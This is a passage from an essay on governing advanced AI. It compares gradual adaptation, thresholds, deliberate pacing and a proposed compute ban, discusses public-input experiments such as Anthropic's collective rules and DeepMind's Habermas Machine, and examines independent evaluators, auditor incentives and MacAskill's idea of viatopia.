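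Slowing down works only if others do too, and each company does best if only its rivals slow down. Governments have the same incentive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's supply of chips. The two governments have agreed on a smaller step, a hotline for AI incidents.

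*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that Amodei assumes good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. An engineer would think about a bridge this way, and the approach is reasonable if alignment is that kind of problem. If it isn't, researchers may spend an extra year working very carefully on the wrong methods.

### Prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States, temporarily pause advanced AI development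 and create a new federal agency.

Scher and colleagues describe how a worldwide ban could work. Governments would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Sixteen such chips, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second and running half the time, would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one. A secret laboratory would therefore need many more chips, which inspectors might find.

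The limit would ban new training runs on the scale of some models that already exist. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the upper limit. Even this limit might not be strict enough, because better methods keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. The plan therefore restricts some research too, and inspectors would have to judge which papers bring superintelligence closer.

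The proposal also needs other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China stopped, the gain might be a couple of years. They would start with a council of these two countries, and they accept that the agreement would create some authoritarian risk.

| Policy | What supporters must know in advance | What people can undo | Who decides |
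|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adaptation | That harms will arrive slowly enough to notice | Most measures, but not a catastrophe | Many bodies, from hospitals to parliaments |
| Thresholds with safeguards | Which measurement signals danger, and which safeguards are enough | The threshold, if nobody has yet crossed it wrongly | Companies under OpenAI's plan, the law under Amodei's |
| Deliberate pacing | That extra time would produce better safety methods | The slower pace, but not a lead lost to a rival | Companies at first, then governments |
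| Prohibition | That the danger justifies the loss, and which research leads to it | The ban, but not the years of lost benefits | Governments, with scientists and the public deciding when it ends |

A ban is the most drastic of these policies, but its supporters want only to prevent one specific evil, so it isn't a blueprint in Popper's sense. Enforcing it looks more like what Popper feared, because it would require inspectors in every country and a small council could change the rules.

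### Who sets the limit and who reads it

All the stricter policies give experts a great deal of power. Few voters could tell whether 10²⁴ calculations is a safe limit, or whether a model is hard to monitor. OpenAI admits that applying its standards would require judgement. Someone also has to decide when scientists agree "broadly", and even if nine in ten were satisfied, the one who disagreed might have found a real fault.

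Britain dealt with a similar problem in research on human embryos. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 it recommended that nobody keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Biologists had told the committee what happens in the embryo at about that stage, but nobody could determine from biology how much an embryo matters. Parliament debated the question and put the limit into law in 1990, and a licensing authority enforced it.

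Elected politicians set the 14-day limit on embryo research, and experts judge whether an embryo has reached it. The limit barely restricted researchers when Parliament adopted it, because no laboratory came close to keeping a human embryo alive that long until 2016. Setting a limit before anyone can reach it is one way around Collingridge's dilemma. This is harder to do with AI, because companies are already building the systems in question and abilities are much harder to measure than days. Parliament also took six years to act on the report, during which scientists and doctors ran a voluntary licensing scheme.

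### Asking the public

Experts could also ask the public what AI should do. In 2023 Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that Siddarth co-founded. They invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on other people's proposals, about 35 votes per person. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the organisers favoured proposals with support across the groups.

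The public's list overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but it put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test.

Ordinary people can write workable rules for AI. But the method Anthropic used to collect their views favoured points on which they already agreed and left out statements that divided them, such as whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty. Anthropic also chose what to do with the answers. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In 2025, OpenAI ran a comparable survey of over 1,000 people around the world. It changed some of its rules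 as a result and declined other changes.

Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher, to address disagreements directly, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The program chose the draft that won a simulated vote based on these predictions. Members then criticised that draft, and the machine revised it.

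Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so this was a modest achievement. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the final statements still included minority views. In a further trial with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, the machine again helped groups to agree.

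The Habermas Machine is an impressive tool, but its name is odd, because Habermas thought that people settle a norm by exchanging reasons and the participants never spoke to one another. A machine that predicts which wording will satisfy everyone might also find a sentence vague enough for opponents to sign while they still disagree. It may work best for writing drafts that people then meet to discuss. In both projects, participants decided nothing that the organisers had to accept.

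### Asking whether to build it

Lovely argues in Obsolete that participants in these exercises are asked how to adjust AI but never whether it should exist. He calls the exercises "market research". He writes that if AI is as important as Amodei believes, a democratic process would begin with the decision whether to build it, and that companies have already made that decision for everyone.

Part of Amodei's reply is that government moves slowly. Lovely quotes him as saying in February 2026 that representative governments might one day contribute to the rules for Claude, but that he wouldn't do this now "because the legislative process is so slow". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his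 conclusion that companies should set standards together while they wait for laws.

When legislatures are slow to act, companies have good reason to behave well in the meantime, but the delay is a poor reason to leave the main decision to them. Companies partly control how fast AI moves, so if Parliament can't keep up, that is partly because of the pace developers have set.

Deciding whether to allow something can also be quicker than writing detailed rules for it. In November 2016, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens began to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for decades. The assembly recommended ending the ban, and voters agreed by 66% to 34% in May 2018, eighteen months after the discussions began. However, the Irish were deciding only for Ireland, while a country that voted against superintelligence would still have to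 live with one that somebody else built.

Lovely is sure that no public would vote for machines meant to replace its labour. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll and also organised the statement on superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. Some of the 64% might also accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, and people who learned that AI might cure a relative's cancer could change their minds. This is a reason to hold a public debate rather than assume its result.

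Amodei accepts part of the criticism. He told CBS in September that he could imagine oversight by a combination of elected governments, though it would take years. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks powerful AI could arrive next year. If both estimates are right, powerful AI could arrive before the oversight is in place.

### Who checks the experts

Most of the checking now depends on companies' consent. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent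 committee of its board. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Amodei had conceded that however long its safety reports were, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). In October the company gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. Customer data and the design of the models stay off limits.

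Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Reuters reported that both had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could say.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that a big bank gets teams of examiners, and that six people will struggle even to read what a large AI company produces. Bank examiners are also backed by the state, whereas METR can publish alarming findings but can't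 order anyone to stop.

A law could give evaluators a firmer position than a voluntary accord, because a company can't withdraw from a law. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Illinois has a law requiring audits. But requiring an audit doesn't guarantee an honest auditor, and it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

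There is good evidence on this from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Auditors under the old system also knew how to measure pollution, but they depended on the factories for future work.

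AI companies could similarly pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to pay evaluators it chose. This would fix the incentive but not the shortage of skilled people, many of whom have worked at the companies or would like to. AI evaluators also have to decide what to measure, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant.

### Keeping good futures within reach

So far these policies have mostly been about what to prevent. The philosopher William MacAskill wants something to aim for, but admitted to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of people and trillions of AI systems would look like. In January 2026 Forethought, the research group where he works, published his essay *Viatopia*, whose title combines the Latin for "way" with the ending of "utopia".

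*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes viatopia as a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. MacAskill suggests that in this state the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. His proposal is roughly that civilisation act like a school-leaver who doesn't know what career she wants but can still stay healthy, learn to write well and avoid debt.

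An approach to governing transformative AI that doesn't require anyone to specify the final society avoids some of the objections to blueprints. Popper could also approve of reducing the risk of catastrophe, which is a definite evil.

Other objections still apply to MacAskill, but less strongly. He assumes that some futures are near the best and that reflection would lead people towards them. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan relied on the same hope, which fails if people's values don't converge. In a 1951 lecture, Oakeshott described politics as sailing a sea without a harbour, where the task is "to keep afloat on an even keel". MacAskill still wants society to reach a destination, though he doesn't claim to know what it is.

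It would also be hard to tell whether a society had reached viatopia or was drifting out of it, because people can't count the good futures that remain possible the way they count measles cases. A government might claim to be keeping options open while it put off elections until citizens had reflected enough. Someone would have to be able to remove that government, so viatopia needs ordinary democratic safeguards as much as any other plan.

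It is also impossible to keep every option open. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up whatever good only superintelligence could do, while building it would rule out a world without it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first failed attempt would also eliminate every other option.
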